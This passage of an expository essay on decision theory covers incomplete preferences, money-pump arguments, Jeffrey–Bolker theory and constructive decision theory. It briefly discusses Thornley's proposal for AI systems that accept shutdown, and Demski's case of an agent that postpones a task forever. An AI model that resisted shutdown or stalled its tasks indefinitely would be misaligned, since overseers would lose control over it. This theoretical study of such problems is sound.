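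Gustafsson's book also contains arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, but these assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the argument for completeness fails, the others depend on an unsupported assumption.

### A set of utility functions

An agent with gaps in her preferences can't have a single utility function that represents them all. If the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg minus a dollar would have less, and she would prefer the album to it, which she doesn't. But we can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions, and count one option as better only if every function in the set ranks it higher.

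| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 5 |
| Egg minus a dollar | 9 | 4 |
| Album | 5 | 10 |
| Painting | 7 | 7 |
| Coin toss between egg and album | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Both functions rank the egg above the egg minus a dollar, but only one ranks the album above the egg. Maria's preferences don't rank the painting against either the egg or the album, but they do rank it below a coin toss between the two. Incomplete preferences can therefore still require her to prefer a gamble to a guaranteed prize.

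Robert Aumann began the study of such preferences in 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, there is a single function that gives one lottery a higher expected value than another whenever the agent strictly prefers it. The average of the two functions above is an example. It assigns 7.5 to the egg and 6.5 to the egg minus a dollar. But it also assigns 7.5 to the album, so anyone who saw only the average would conclude that Maria was indifferent between the egg and the album.

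In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a theorem that preserves the gaps. If preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for all lotteries *P* and *Q*,

*P* ⪯ *Q* exactly when E_P(*u*) ≤ E_Q(*u*) for every *u* in *U*.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers the special case in which one function is enough. In general, the set isn't unique. For instance, we could add the average of the two functions in the table, because the average agrees with them whenever they agree with each other.

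The result is less tidy when the agent's probabilities also have to come from her preferences. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau (2006) removes completeness from Francis Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities. The remaining axioms give a set of expected utilities in which a prize may have different values in different states, as £10 did for the Maria who valued everything more on wet days. At least one member of the set has to consist of an ordinary probability function and an ordinary utility function. Nau has to strengthen one of the other axioms to ensure that every member does.

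Incomplete preferences also cause a puzzle about gambles that doesn't arise with complete preferences. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a case of this kind in 2010. A coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and the left box also contains a dollar. Both of Maria's utility functions favour the left box. But whichever way the coin landed, she would have no preference if she could look inside, because an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between an egg and an album. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss the principle of stochastic dominance, which requires Maria to prefer the left box because it gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given standard and a better chance of reaching some.

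### Petersen's rule

Thornley has also proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. The proposal requires agents that keep their gaps and remain competent. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen tries to prove that such agents are possible.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and, when they leave a choice open, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He requires only that no cycle of preferences contain a strict preference, not that preferences be transitive. This condition holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking extends the agent's preferences.

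His choice rule is called dynamic strong maximality. The agent first eliminates every plan that is worse than another available plan. It then eliminates any remaining plan if it is indifferent between that plan and an eliminated one. Finally, it rejects any plan that was, at an earlier point, strictly worse than another remaining plan. In Chang's example, the rule leaves Maria with the album at the second step, as Thornley's policy does.

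Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule are invulnerable under several assumptions about how they plan. An agent may pick its favourite plan afresh at every step, or work backwards from predictions of its own later choices. The results also extend to uncertainty. There, the proof for agents that pick afresh requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, while the proof for agents that work backwards does not. A third kind of agent commits to a plan at the start and carries it out regardless, so it avoids dominated plans more or less by definition.

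These theorems refute step 1 for agents that foresee their options, since such an agent can lack a utility function and still avoid a sure loss. They don't show that the agent's behaviour would look unusual.

### One plan, one rate of exchange

Yudkowsky's fruit example fits agents with gaps in their preferences well. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with.

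Suppose Alice likes having more of either fruit but can't compare apples with oranges. Each trade on its own is compatible with her preferences, but the whole sequence is a mistake. To avoid such mistakes, she has to make all the trades in a plan fit a single rate of exchange, though that rate could be two apples to an orange or four.

The proof of the complete class theorem makes this precise if we replace states of the world with the agent's utility functions. Suppose the agent has finitely many utility functions and finitely many plans, and can also choose between plans at random. Then every undominated plan maximises a weighted sum of its utility functions, for some positive weights. An agent whose only utility function was that sum could have chosen the same plan. So we can't tell whether an agent has gaps in its preferences by watching it carry out a single plan that it chose with full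 knowledge of its options. This is a good part of what Yudkowsky wanted to show.

But the weights belong to the plan, not to Alice. She may choose a plan with different weights another time, and she has no reason to regard either choice as a mistake. One of Thornley's commenters compared such an agent to someone who picks a utility function by rolling a die before each game and then follows it until the game ends.

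The agent's first arbitrary choice restricts some of its later choices, but not all of them. If Maria turns down the album for the egg, Thornley's policy requires her to refuse the album minus a dollar, but she can still lack a preference between the egg and the album *plus* a dollar. Thornley accepts that an agent who had made enough varied choices would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though he thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

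Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and argues that it is mostly a confusion. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay to water. He proves that agents that encounter options they had never thought of always keep some gaps in their preferences, however many choices they make. If no new options appear, the agent's preferences don't become more complete at all.

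Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent would want to complete its preferences. They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and change it only if both agree. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and are offered only these two changes, they are stuck with it even though both prefer pepperoni.

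John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. Suppose that over a hundred evenings, John's concession would turn ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and David's would turn twenty anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. If a coin toss decides whether David's concession applies, it turns ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni on average. Together, the two concessions leave the amount of anchovy unchanged on average and replace ten mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both men prefer to mushroom. Under the contract, the committee behaves as if it had a complete ranking.

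The contract shows that a committee with vetoes can do badly, but this committee follows Wentworth's old rule of trading only for something strictly better. An agent following that rule passed up a sure dollar in the example of the egg and the album. An agent that plans ahead could get the same pepperoni by choosing the better plan at the start, because that plan ranks higher on both utility functions, and it could keep the gaps in its preferences for later decisions. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their committee is inconsistent, since it looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. They also note that the contract may fail if John and David disagree about which trades are likely.

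### Whether advanced agents would avoid exploitation

Even if step 1 were true, step 2 might be false. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects every part of the argument, although he disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds on that reading.

Bales thinks the money-pump argument fails most clearly for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. The closest example is an agent who will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some disaster, and also a 1 per cent chance, a 0.1 per cent chance and so on without end. The agent may be paying too much, but it isn't accepting a certain loss, because the disaster might have happened if it hadn't paid. An AI system that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcome would behave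 this way, and Bales sees no reason to assume that an advanced system couldn't.

He also doubts that competition eliminates every exploitable agent. Company boards decide by majority vote, and majorities can have cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, as Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies have still kept majority voting, presumably because hardly anyone uses these cycles to take their money or because voting has other benefits.

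An agent gains nothing from being immune to a money pump that nobody will ever operate. A real swindler usually relies on lies or threats, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still believe a lie. Consistency also has drawbacks. Maximising expected utility exactly can require an impossible amount of calculation, and the effort might be better used to learn how the stock market works. An agent with cyclic preferences might not even want a consistent successor, because any successor with transitive preferences would have to give up one of the agent's preferences and might spend resources on things the agent considers worse.

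Bales thinks a weaker argument survives. Developers' efforts to make AI systems competent will probably push the systems *towards* maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them. To predict what such a system would do, we would also need to know something about its goals, since, as Shah pointed out, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales suggests that evidence about those goals could come from how developers train current systems, or from general reasons to expect simple goals.

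## Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which puts value on propositions

Money-pump arguments and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem both assume that an agent ranks outcomes, such as slices of pizza, and gambles over those outcomes. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that doesn't separate outcomes from gambles. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, such as "I go for a swim with friends" and "it rains on Saturday", and gives each of them both a probability and a utility. The mathematician Ethan Bolker provided the axioms in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and a second paper a year later.

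### The averaging rule

One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the swim is itself a kind of gamble. How much Maria wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely she is to drown. Any more detailed description of the swim would also describe a gamble.

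Jeffrey therefore used one rule for everything. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, then

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*) × *U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) × *U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 38 per cent chance that she will swim without getting cramp, which has utility 10, and a 2 per cent chance that she will swim and get cramp, which has utility −30. The utility of swimming is (0.38 × 10 − 0.02 × 30)/0.4 = 8. We divide by 0.4, the chance that she swims at all, because we want to know how good things would be if she swam.

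The −30 is an average too. It might combine a 0.1 per cent chance that she swims, gets cramp and drowns (utility −600) with a 1.9 per cent chance that she swims, gets cramp and recovers (utility 0). If we put these two figures into the calculation instead of the −30, the swim still has utility 8. We get the same answer however we divide up a proposition. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list this among the theory's advantages.

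Savage's agent has to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, however strange. The LessWrong post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's theory, Maria combines propositions only with words like "or" and "not", and each proposition keeps the probability she gives it. She can leave out whatever she considers impossible and include propositions about what she will do or believe.

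### Bolker's theorem

Bolker proved that a suitable ranking of propositions yields both probabilities and utilities. Besides a technical continuity condition, he assumed the following.

1. The propositions form a complete, atomless algebra. An algebra contains "not *A*" and "*A* or *B*" whenever it contains *A* and *B*. It is complete if it also contains the "or" of any infinite collection of its propositions. It is atomless if every proposition except the contradiction splits into two more specific ones, neither of them a contradiction.
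2. The agent's ranking of all propositions except the contradiction is complete and transitive.
3. Averaging: if *A* and *B* exclude each other and she prefers *A*, then "*A* or *B*" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between *A* and *B*, "*A* or *B*" ranks with them.
4. Impartiality: suppose she is indifferent between *A* and *B*, and *C* ranks higher or lower than they do. If she is also indifferent between "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*", then the same holds when any other proposition replaces *C*. (All these propositions must exclude one another.)

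The Impartiality axiom is about probability. Let *A* and *B* both have utility 0, and let *C* have utility 10 and probability 0.1. If *A* has probability 0.1, "*A* or *C*" has utility 5. If *B* has probability 0.3, "*B* or *C*" has utility 2.5. Maria is indifferent between the two combinations only if *A* and *B* are equally probable, so her preferences between them can be used to test for equal probability. The axiom ensures that this test gives the same result for every *C*. Broome finds the axiom unsatisfactory because we can see why it is reasonable only by assuming the averaging formula, which the axiom is supposed to help prove. He thinks one of Savage's axioms has the same fault.

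Under these conditions there are a probability function *P* and a second function *V*, which can be negative, such that

*A* ⪯ *B* exactly when *V*(*A*)/*P*(*A*) ≤ *V*(*B*)/*P*(*B*).

*V* and *P* are both additive, so if *A* and *B* cannot both be true, *V*(*A* or *B*) = *V*(*A*) + *V*(*B*), and the same holds for *P*. The utility of *A* is *V*(*A*)/*P*(*A*). For Maria's swim, *V* is 3.2 and *P* is 0.4, so the utility is 8.

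The averaging axiom is much weaker than independence, which covers mixtures in any proportion. But the Allais choices are no easier to explain, because Maria still maximises an average.

The first condition removes complete worlds. Imagine a dart that lands at random on a line one metre long, and let each proposition be that it lands in a certain region. If we ignore differences of zero length, these propositions form a complete, atomless algebra, and Broome says that no simpler one exists. We can always divide a region further, but never down to one exact point. Since a point has zero length, the proposition that the dart lands there counts as the contradiction in this algebra.

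We could still draw a curve above the line and let the utility of each region be the curve's average height there. That curve is a utility function on complete descriptions of where the dart lands. But we can change its height at any single point without changing the utility of any region, so Maria's preferences don't determine the utility of any particular point.

Bolker's axioms require excluding whatever has probability zero, although one of the commenters on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objected that such things can happen, as when the dart lands on a particular point. If *B* had probability zero, "*A* or *B*" would have the same utility as *A*, which violates averaging whenever Maria prefers *A* to *B* or *B* to *A*.

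### Different probabilities for the same preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are unique up to scale, and Savage's probabilities are unique, but Bolker's theorem guarantees less uniqueness. Suppose Maria will spend tonight at a concert, at a film or at home, and doesn't care about any other details. Two different pairs of probabilities and utilities fit her preferences.

| Proposition | First probability | First utility | Second probability | Second utility |
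|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Concert or film | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| Film | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Concert or home | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Film or home | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| Home | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

Both columns of utilities put the six propositions in the same order. We get the second pair by multiplying each probability by 1 + *cU*, where *U* is the first utility and *c* is 1/2, and dividing each utility by the same amount. Any other *c* works as long as 1 + *cU* is always positive. If *c* is 0.99, an evening at home has a probability of 1/400 and a utility of −100. We therefore can't tell from Maria's ranking whether she considers an evening at home fairly likely and slightly disappointing, or very unlikely and dreadful.

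Zynda's rival to Savage's representation used degrees of belief that were not probabilities. In the table, both sets of beliefs are probabilities, and Maria maximises expected utility on both. On the first set, the concert and home are equally likely, but on the second the concert is three times as likely as home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain that the two sets must order some pair of propositions differently, because two probability functions on an infinite domain of this kind are identical if they put every proposition in the same order.

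Savage could settle the matter by offering Maria bets on where she will spend the evening. In Bolker's theory, she need not have preferences about such bets. We can fix the probabilities by adding her direct judgements of which propositions are more likely. They are also fixed if her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, though Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explained what would be special about such preferences. (Her own probabilities must still make every expected utility finite, so the theory doesn't rescue de Blanc's agent.)

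Another LessWrong post, *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, calls the change from one pair to another a rotation and treats the freedom as a strength. People seem to have some room to trade probability against value when they describe their own attitudes. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a description of preferences, but anyone who wants to discover Maria's beliefs still needs evidence beyond her preferences.

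### A button that nobody may ever press

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, a rational agent's preferences are a utility function on such worlds, and a program can compute the function to any required precision. Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he can't recall anyone defending the view in writing. But it is tempting to assume that the function is computable, because an agent apparently has to calculate its utilities to use them.

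In his counterexample, Maria gets utility 10 if she ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day she presses the button and a 0 on every other day. No program can compute the utility of every string, even to within one unit.

1. Suppose a program could. Given the string that consists entirely of zeros, it must eventually print a number no higher than −9.
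2. It can read only finitely many digits before it prints. Say it reads the first 1,000.
3. Now give it a history in which Maria presses the button on day 1,001. The first 1,000 digits are the same, so it prints the same number, but the correct utility is 10.

The function is limit-computable, since a program can output −10 until it finds a 1 and then switch to 10. If Maria never presses the button, the output is correct from the start, but nothing ever confirms it.

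Maria can still have computable expectations about the button without ever evaluating an infinite history. In Demski's example, she gives probability 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. Her expected utility is therefore 0 at the start. After *n* days without a press, the probability that she will ever press it is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). Her expected utility falls to about −3.3 after one day, −7.8 after three and −9.98 after ten. Pressing the button has utility 10, so she should press it immediately.

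These calculations include probabilities for Maria's own actions. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense for someone still deciding. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Demski's second complaint about reductive utility is that if worlds are arrangements of quarks and Maria cares about beauty, her utility function must contain a procedure for finding beauty among the quarks. She would also need a new function whenever physicists replaced quarks with something else in their theories. In Jeffrey's theory, she can have preferences about tables and friends without knowing what they are made of, and can add propositions about quarks later.

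London and Mohseni use the theory to study agents who refine their values in this way. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first, neither sees any advantage in sharing it over fighting for it. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Suppose sharing had utility 0 for both because it combined two equally likely divisions, one with utility 5 and one with utility −5. Once they can tell the two divisions apart, they can choose the better one. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, refining one's values before acting has positive expected utility.

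The orange is an easy case because the new propositions divide up an old one, and the averaging rule connects their utilities to the old one's. In harder cases, a concept turns out not to fit the world at all. For example, someone might want two events in different galaxies to happen at the same moment, then learn from relativity that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether they did. The averaging rule doesn't determine which new proposition should take over the old one's value.

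### Changing one's mind by thinking

People also change their minds without observing anything, for instance by finishing a calculation. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires an agent to assign probability 1 from the beginning to every logical consequence of what it already knows. Demski therefore prefers to base his position on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

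We can think of these probabilities as prices for tickets that each pay £1 if a statement is true. Suppose an agent keeps charging 50p for tickets on a long series of statements, and nine out of ten turn out to be true. A trader who noticed the pattern could make a steady profit by buying every ticket. Logical induction requires the agent to adjust its prices so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. It puts no other constraint on how the agent revises them. In Demski's proposal, the agent treats utility like any other unknown quantity and keeps revising its estimate, so it doesn't need a utility function on worlds.

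This method doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle, such as whether Maria will ever press the button. Suppose that pressing it on day *t* is worth 11 − 1/*t*, or 10 today and 10.5 tomorrow, and never pressing it is worth −10. If she is 99 per cent sure that she will press it tomorrow, and thinks that otherwise she never will, waiting has expected utility 0.99 × 10.5 − 0.01 × 10, or about 10.3, so she waits. Demski accepts that an agent using logical induction could put off such a task for ever, because no day's evidence contradicts the belief that it will act eventually. He sees this as a problem for people who build AI systems, since they might strongly object to this behaviour.

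### Whether a utility function would do just as well

In the comments, one critic argued that Demski had made the button difficult by choosing a bad description of the world. A utility function for the button needs only two inputs, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", and a program can easily assign 10 to one and −10 to the other. Estimating the probability of each is the difficult part, and Jeffrey's agent has to do that too. On this view, utility functions are at least as general as Jeffrey's theory.

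Demski replied that Maria observes only whether she has pressed the button *today*, so a description with two possible worlds can't represent what she sees. The critic answered that the inputs to her utility function need not include everything she has beliefs about. Demski then conceded that his post had argued only for an alternative to one view of utility functions, but he still denied that utility functions are more general. Given probabilities and a utility function on worlds, we can always calculate the utilities of propositions by averaging. He had heard that one can also derive a utility function on worlds from the utilities of propositions, using ultrafilters like those in Lauwers's ranking of futures, but he hadn't found the construction. He also doubted that computable utilities for propositions would always yield a computable function on worlds, and his button example shows that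 they don't always do so.

The critic is right that the button gives no reason to abandon utility functions. The function that Demski calls uncomputable is well defined, and his calculation of Maria's expectations uses its two values. The example does refute the idea that an agent can use a utility function only if it can evaluate complete histories.

A later review below Demski's post questions whether Jeffrey's theory makes even the calculation easier. Suppose we choose a computer program at random, picking program *k* with probability 1/2ᵏ, and Maria presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. We can calculate the probability that she presses it during any finite series of days. But the probability that she ever presses it is the uncomputable number *h*. Her expected utility, 20*h* − 10, is therefore uncomputable too, even though she has only two propositions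 to evaluate.

The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and would rather understand the computable case properly first. A related worry in the comments was that an agent with uncomputable utilities may have no best policy, like the agent with Wyeth and Hutter's button. Demski accepts such utilities because he doesn't want to rule out preferences that people might have.

The reviewer agrees that changes in the agent's picture of the world are a real problem, but finds only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their utilities, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves sensibly. The reviewer adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism, another theory, handles the problem while keeping a utility function, though with restrictions of its own. Demski has since said that the post presented a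 false dichotomy and conflated several separate points, and credits Jeffrey with most of its insights.

### Good news and good decisions

Broome considers a more familiar objection, about choice. You and your twin each decide whether to be nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You care only about yourself, but the two of you think so alike that there is, say, a 90 per cent chance you will act alike. The averaging rule then gives "I am nice" a utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I am nasty" a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

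However, your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. Most philosophers conclude that you should be nasty. Broome replies that the theory is still correct about value, since you would be pleased to learn that you were going to be nice. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly separates describing an agent's attitudes from telling it what to choose. Joyce kept Jeffrey's propositions and added a rule for judging an action only by what it causes.

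Broome also examined whether a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 holds in Bolker's theory. Suppose that every person's preferences, and society's, obey the axioms of expected utility, and that society prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody. Harsanyi proved that society's utility function is then a sum of individual ones. In Bolker's theory the result can fail, because people's probabilities may disagree in ways that no rotation can remove.

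To restore the result, Broome assumes that everybody's utilities are unlimited in both directions. He also assumes that for anything that could happen to one person, there is something equally good or bad for that person that leaves everyone else indifferent. For instance, something would have to be as bad as a nuclear war for Maria while nobody else minded it. Broome finds this second assumption implausible. He had expected the theorem to be easier to prove with more utility functions to choose from. He suggests that the theorem may hold in other theories only because they give people preferences about gambles that could never take place.

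### What changes when propositions have utilities

The technical difference between Savage's theory and Jeffrey's may be small. The 2009 blog post *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* says it is unimportant as long as Savage's "consequences" include everything an agent might care about. But the post also says the word has led to serious mistakes about human values, because people also care about things we wouldn't normally call consequences, like rolling down a hill. Such mistakes are harder to make with Jeffrey's theory, which also doesn't require Maria to be able to value an entire universe before she can value a swim.

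The theory doesn't help Maria compare the egg with the album, because Bolker's theorem requires her to rank the propositions "I have the egg" and "I have the album." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could complete her preferences without breaking the other rules. Maria's preferences pass this test, but different ways of filling the gaps may lead to different utilities.

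Dewey's trick still works if the robot assigns a nonzero probability to departing from its program. We can assign utility 1 to the proposition "I do what my program would do" and 0 to its negation.

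## Describing choice with programs and selection functions

Savage's theorem requires a list of states and outcomes before anyone expresses a preference, and Bolker's requires a ranking of infinitely many propositions. But people mostly choose between instructions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" or "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares, and otherwise buy Google". Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, take such instructions as the objects of choice and construct the states and outcomes afterwards. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, describe an agent by its rule for choosing, which need not maximise anything.

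### Programs and the cancellation axiom

Blume and colleagues write the instructions in a small programming language. It contains finitely many basic choices, finitely many yes-or-no tests, and the form *if t then a, else b*, where *a* and *b* can themselves be programs. Suppose Maria's basic choices for Saturday are the museum and a picnic, and the only test is whether it rains. Her programs can then do four different things.

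| Program | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| If rain then museum, else picnic | Museum | Picnic |
| If rain then picnic, else museum | Picnic | Museum |
| Museum | Museum | Museum |
| Picnic | Picnic | Picnic |

Whatever the weather, one of the two conditional programs results in a museum visit and the other in a picnic, and the same is true of the two unconditional programs. The cancellation axiom therefore implies that if Maria ranks "if rain then museum, else picnic" at least as high as "picnic", she must rank "museum" at least as high as "if rain then picnic, else museum". In both comparisons, the programs differ only when it rains, when the first results in a museum visit and the second in a picnic.

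In general, suppose two lists of programs have the same length and, for every combination of test answers, produce the same basic choices the same number of times. If the agent ranks each program in the first list, except the last, at least as high as its counterpart in the second, she must rank the last program in the second list at least as high as the last in the first.

Cancellation implies transitivity and the form of independence in the example, but is stronger than the two together. Suppose Maria can also go to the cinema. She prefers "museum if it rains, cinema if not" to the reverse, so rain must make the museum more appealing relative to the cinema. She also prefers "cinema if it rains, picnic if not" to the reverse, so rain must make the cinema more appealing relative to the picnic. By cancellation, she must rank "museum if it rains, picnic if not" at least as high as its reverse.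 Blume and colleagues give an example of preferences that violate this requirement but satisfy transitivity and this form of independence.

Their representation theorem for programs without randomisation applies to complete preferences as follows. The preferences satisfy cancellation if and only if there are a finite set of states, a finite set of outcomes, a probability *p* for each state and a utility function *u* on outcomes such that, for all programs *a* and *b*,

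*a* ⪯ *b* exactly when Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*(*s*)) ≤ Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*b*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

Here *a*(*s*) is the outcome of program *a* in state *s*. If the preferences are incomplete, a slightly stronger version of cancellation yields a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function, and *b* ranks at least as high as *a* when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair.

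### What the theorem constructs

For complete preferences, the states can be the possible combinations of answers to the tests. The proof first gives every basic choice a score in every state. Suppose the museum scores 3 in the rain, a picnic scores 2 in dry weather, and everything else scores 0. The four programs in the table then score 5, 0, 3 and 2, which ranks them as Maria might.

The proof turns scores into expected utilities by treating "museum in the rain" and "museum in dry weather" as different outcomes, assigning any positive probabilities to the states, and dividing each score by the probability of its state. If rain has probability 1/2, the museum in the rain has utility 6 and the dry picnic has utility 4. If rain has probability 1/100, the utilities are 300 and about 2.02. Both pairs fit all of Maria's preferences, so we can't tell from them whether she expects rain.

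Blume and colleagues acknowledge that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes. The probabilities become unique if we supply outcomes such as sums of money, add lotteries to the language, and assume that Maria has complete preferences and ranks lotteries over money the same way whatever the tests show. But these additions bring back much of what Savage assumed.

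The theory is constructive in that it builds the states and outcomes, which Savage assumes. It builds them from preferences together with tests and basic choices that somebody must supply. The proof is not constructive in the way Prasad's is, because part of it is by contradiction. But if Maria has completely ranked a finite list of programs, we can compute suitable scores by solving a finite set of linear inequalities. The list may be long, because five tests have 32 combinations of answers, so even two basic choices allow 2³², or over four billion, programs that do different things. The theorem therefore requires preferences only over the programs we want to study.

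### Two descriptions of the same fact

In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the results of each treatment were stated as the number of patients out of 100 who would survive, 18 per cent of people preferred radiation. The share was 44 per cent when the same results were stated as the number who would die.

In the theory of Blume and colleagues, "90 of 100 patients live through surgery" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests. The agent has a theory of the world, which is a set of statements she takes for granted. If those statements include that the two tests are equivalent, cancellation requires her to be indifferent between programs that differ only in which test they use. Otherwise she can prefer one program to the other and still maximise expected utility, because in some of her states one description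 is true and the other is false.

The same method works for logic. Suppose one ticket pays if Ann and Bob both come to a party, or if Carol comes. Another pays unless Ann and Carol both stay away or Bob and Carol both stay away. The tickets always pay in the same cases, but few people would notice this immediately. To represent someone who doesn't, we list the descriptions that appear in her programs and allow every assignment of "true" and "false" to them, including logically impossible ones. The theorem still holds when these assignments replace the combinations of answers.

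This removes an assumption from experiments on rationality. An experimenter who concludes from people's answers to a word problem that they don't maximise expected utility is also assuming that they understood the words as the experimenter did. The drawback is that cancellation restricts an agent less when she has more states, because two lists of programs have to match in all of them. Blume and colleagues suggest measuring framing bias by the probability of the states in which one of two equivalent descriptions is true and the other is false. But as the rain example shows, preferences over programs may not determine that probability.

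*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends the approach to vaguely described actions, such as "make the minimum wage $15", which leaves open whether businesses will close or automate jobs. Its theorem uses the agent's preferences to derive how she fills in the missing details, as if she imagined the closest state in which the description is true. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023) proves a similar theorem for sequences of actions.

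### Agents as selection functions

Hedges and colleagues start with a *context*, a map *p* from each move an agent could make to its result. A selection function takes the whole map and returns the acceptable moves:

ε : (*X* → *R*) → sets of moves in *X*,

where *X* is the set of moves and *R* the set of results. (Bjorndahl and Halpern use the same term for the rule that picks the closest state.)

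Suppose Maria is one of three judges who vote for Ana, Ben or Cleo. Her moves are the three votes, and the result is the winner. If she assigns utility 2 to a win for Cleo, 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, her selection function is arg max, which returns every vote that leads to the highest utility. If she only cares about having voted for the winner, her selection function instead returns the *fixed points* of the map from her vote to the winner, which are the votes that match the result they lead to. Hedges and colleagues call this a Keynesian agent, after John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to people trying to guess the most popular entry in a beauty contest.

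| Context | Winner if she votes for Ana, Ben, Cleo | Arg max returns | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others split between Ana and Ben, and Ben wins a three-way tie | Ana, Ben, Ben | Ana | Ana, Ben |
| Both others vote for Ben | Ben, Ben, Ben | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Ben |
| Only Maria's vote counts | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Cleo | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Only Maria's vote counts, but a clerk swaps Ana and Ben | Ben, Ana, Cleo | Cleo | Cleo |

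In the first context, the three votes have utilities 1, 0 and 0, so the maximiser votes for Ana even though she likes Cleo best. The last two contexts have the same possible winners, so the maximiser wants the same result in both. The Keynesian agent is happy with any winner in one context but only with Cleo in the other, because she cares how the result comes about. If the clerk instead replaced every name with the next on the list, there would be no fixed point, and the Keynesian agent would be equally satisfied with any vote.

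Other selection functions describe a diner who orders the second most expensive wine, or someone who breaks the law only when an illegal move pays more than a certain amount. Another returns every move except those whose result is worse than another available result, so it works for incomplete preferences. If Maria can have the egg, the egg minus a dollar or the album, it returns the egg and the album. Such rules are also easy to combine. For example, the diner might first narrow the list to Chardonnays, if there are any, and then pick the second most expensive.

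### Translating back into utilities

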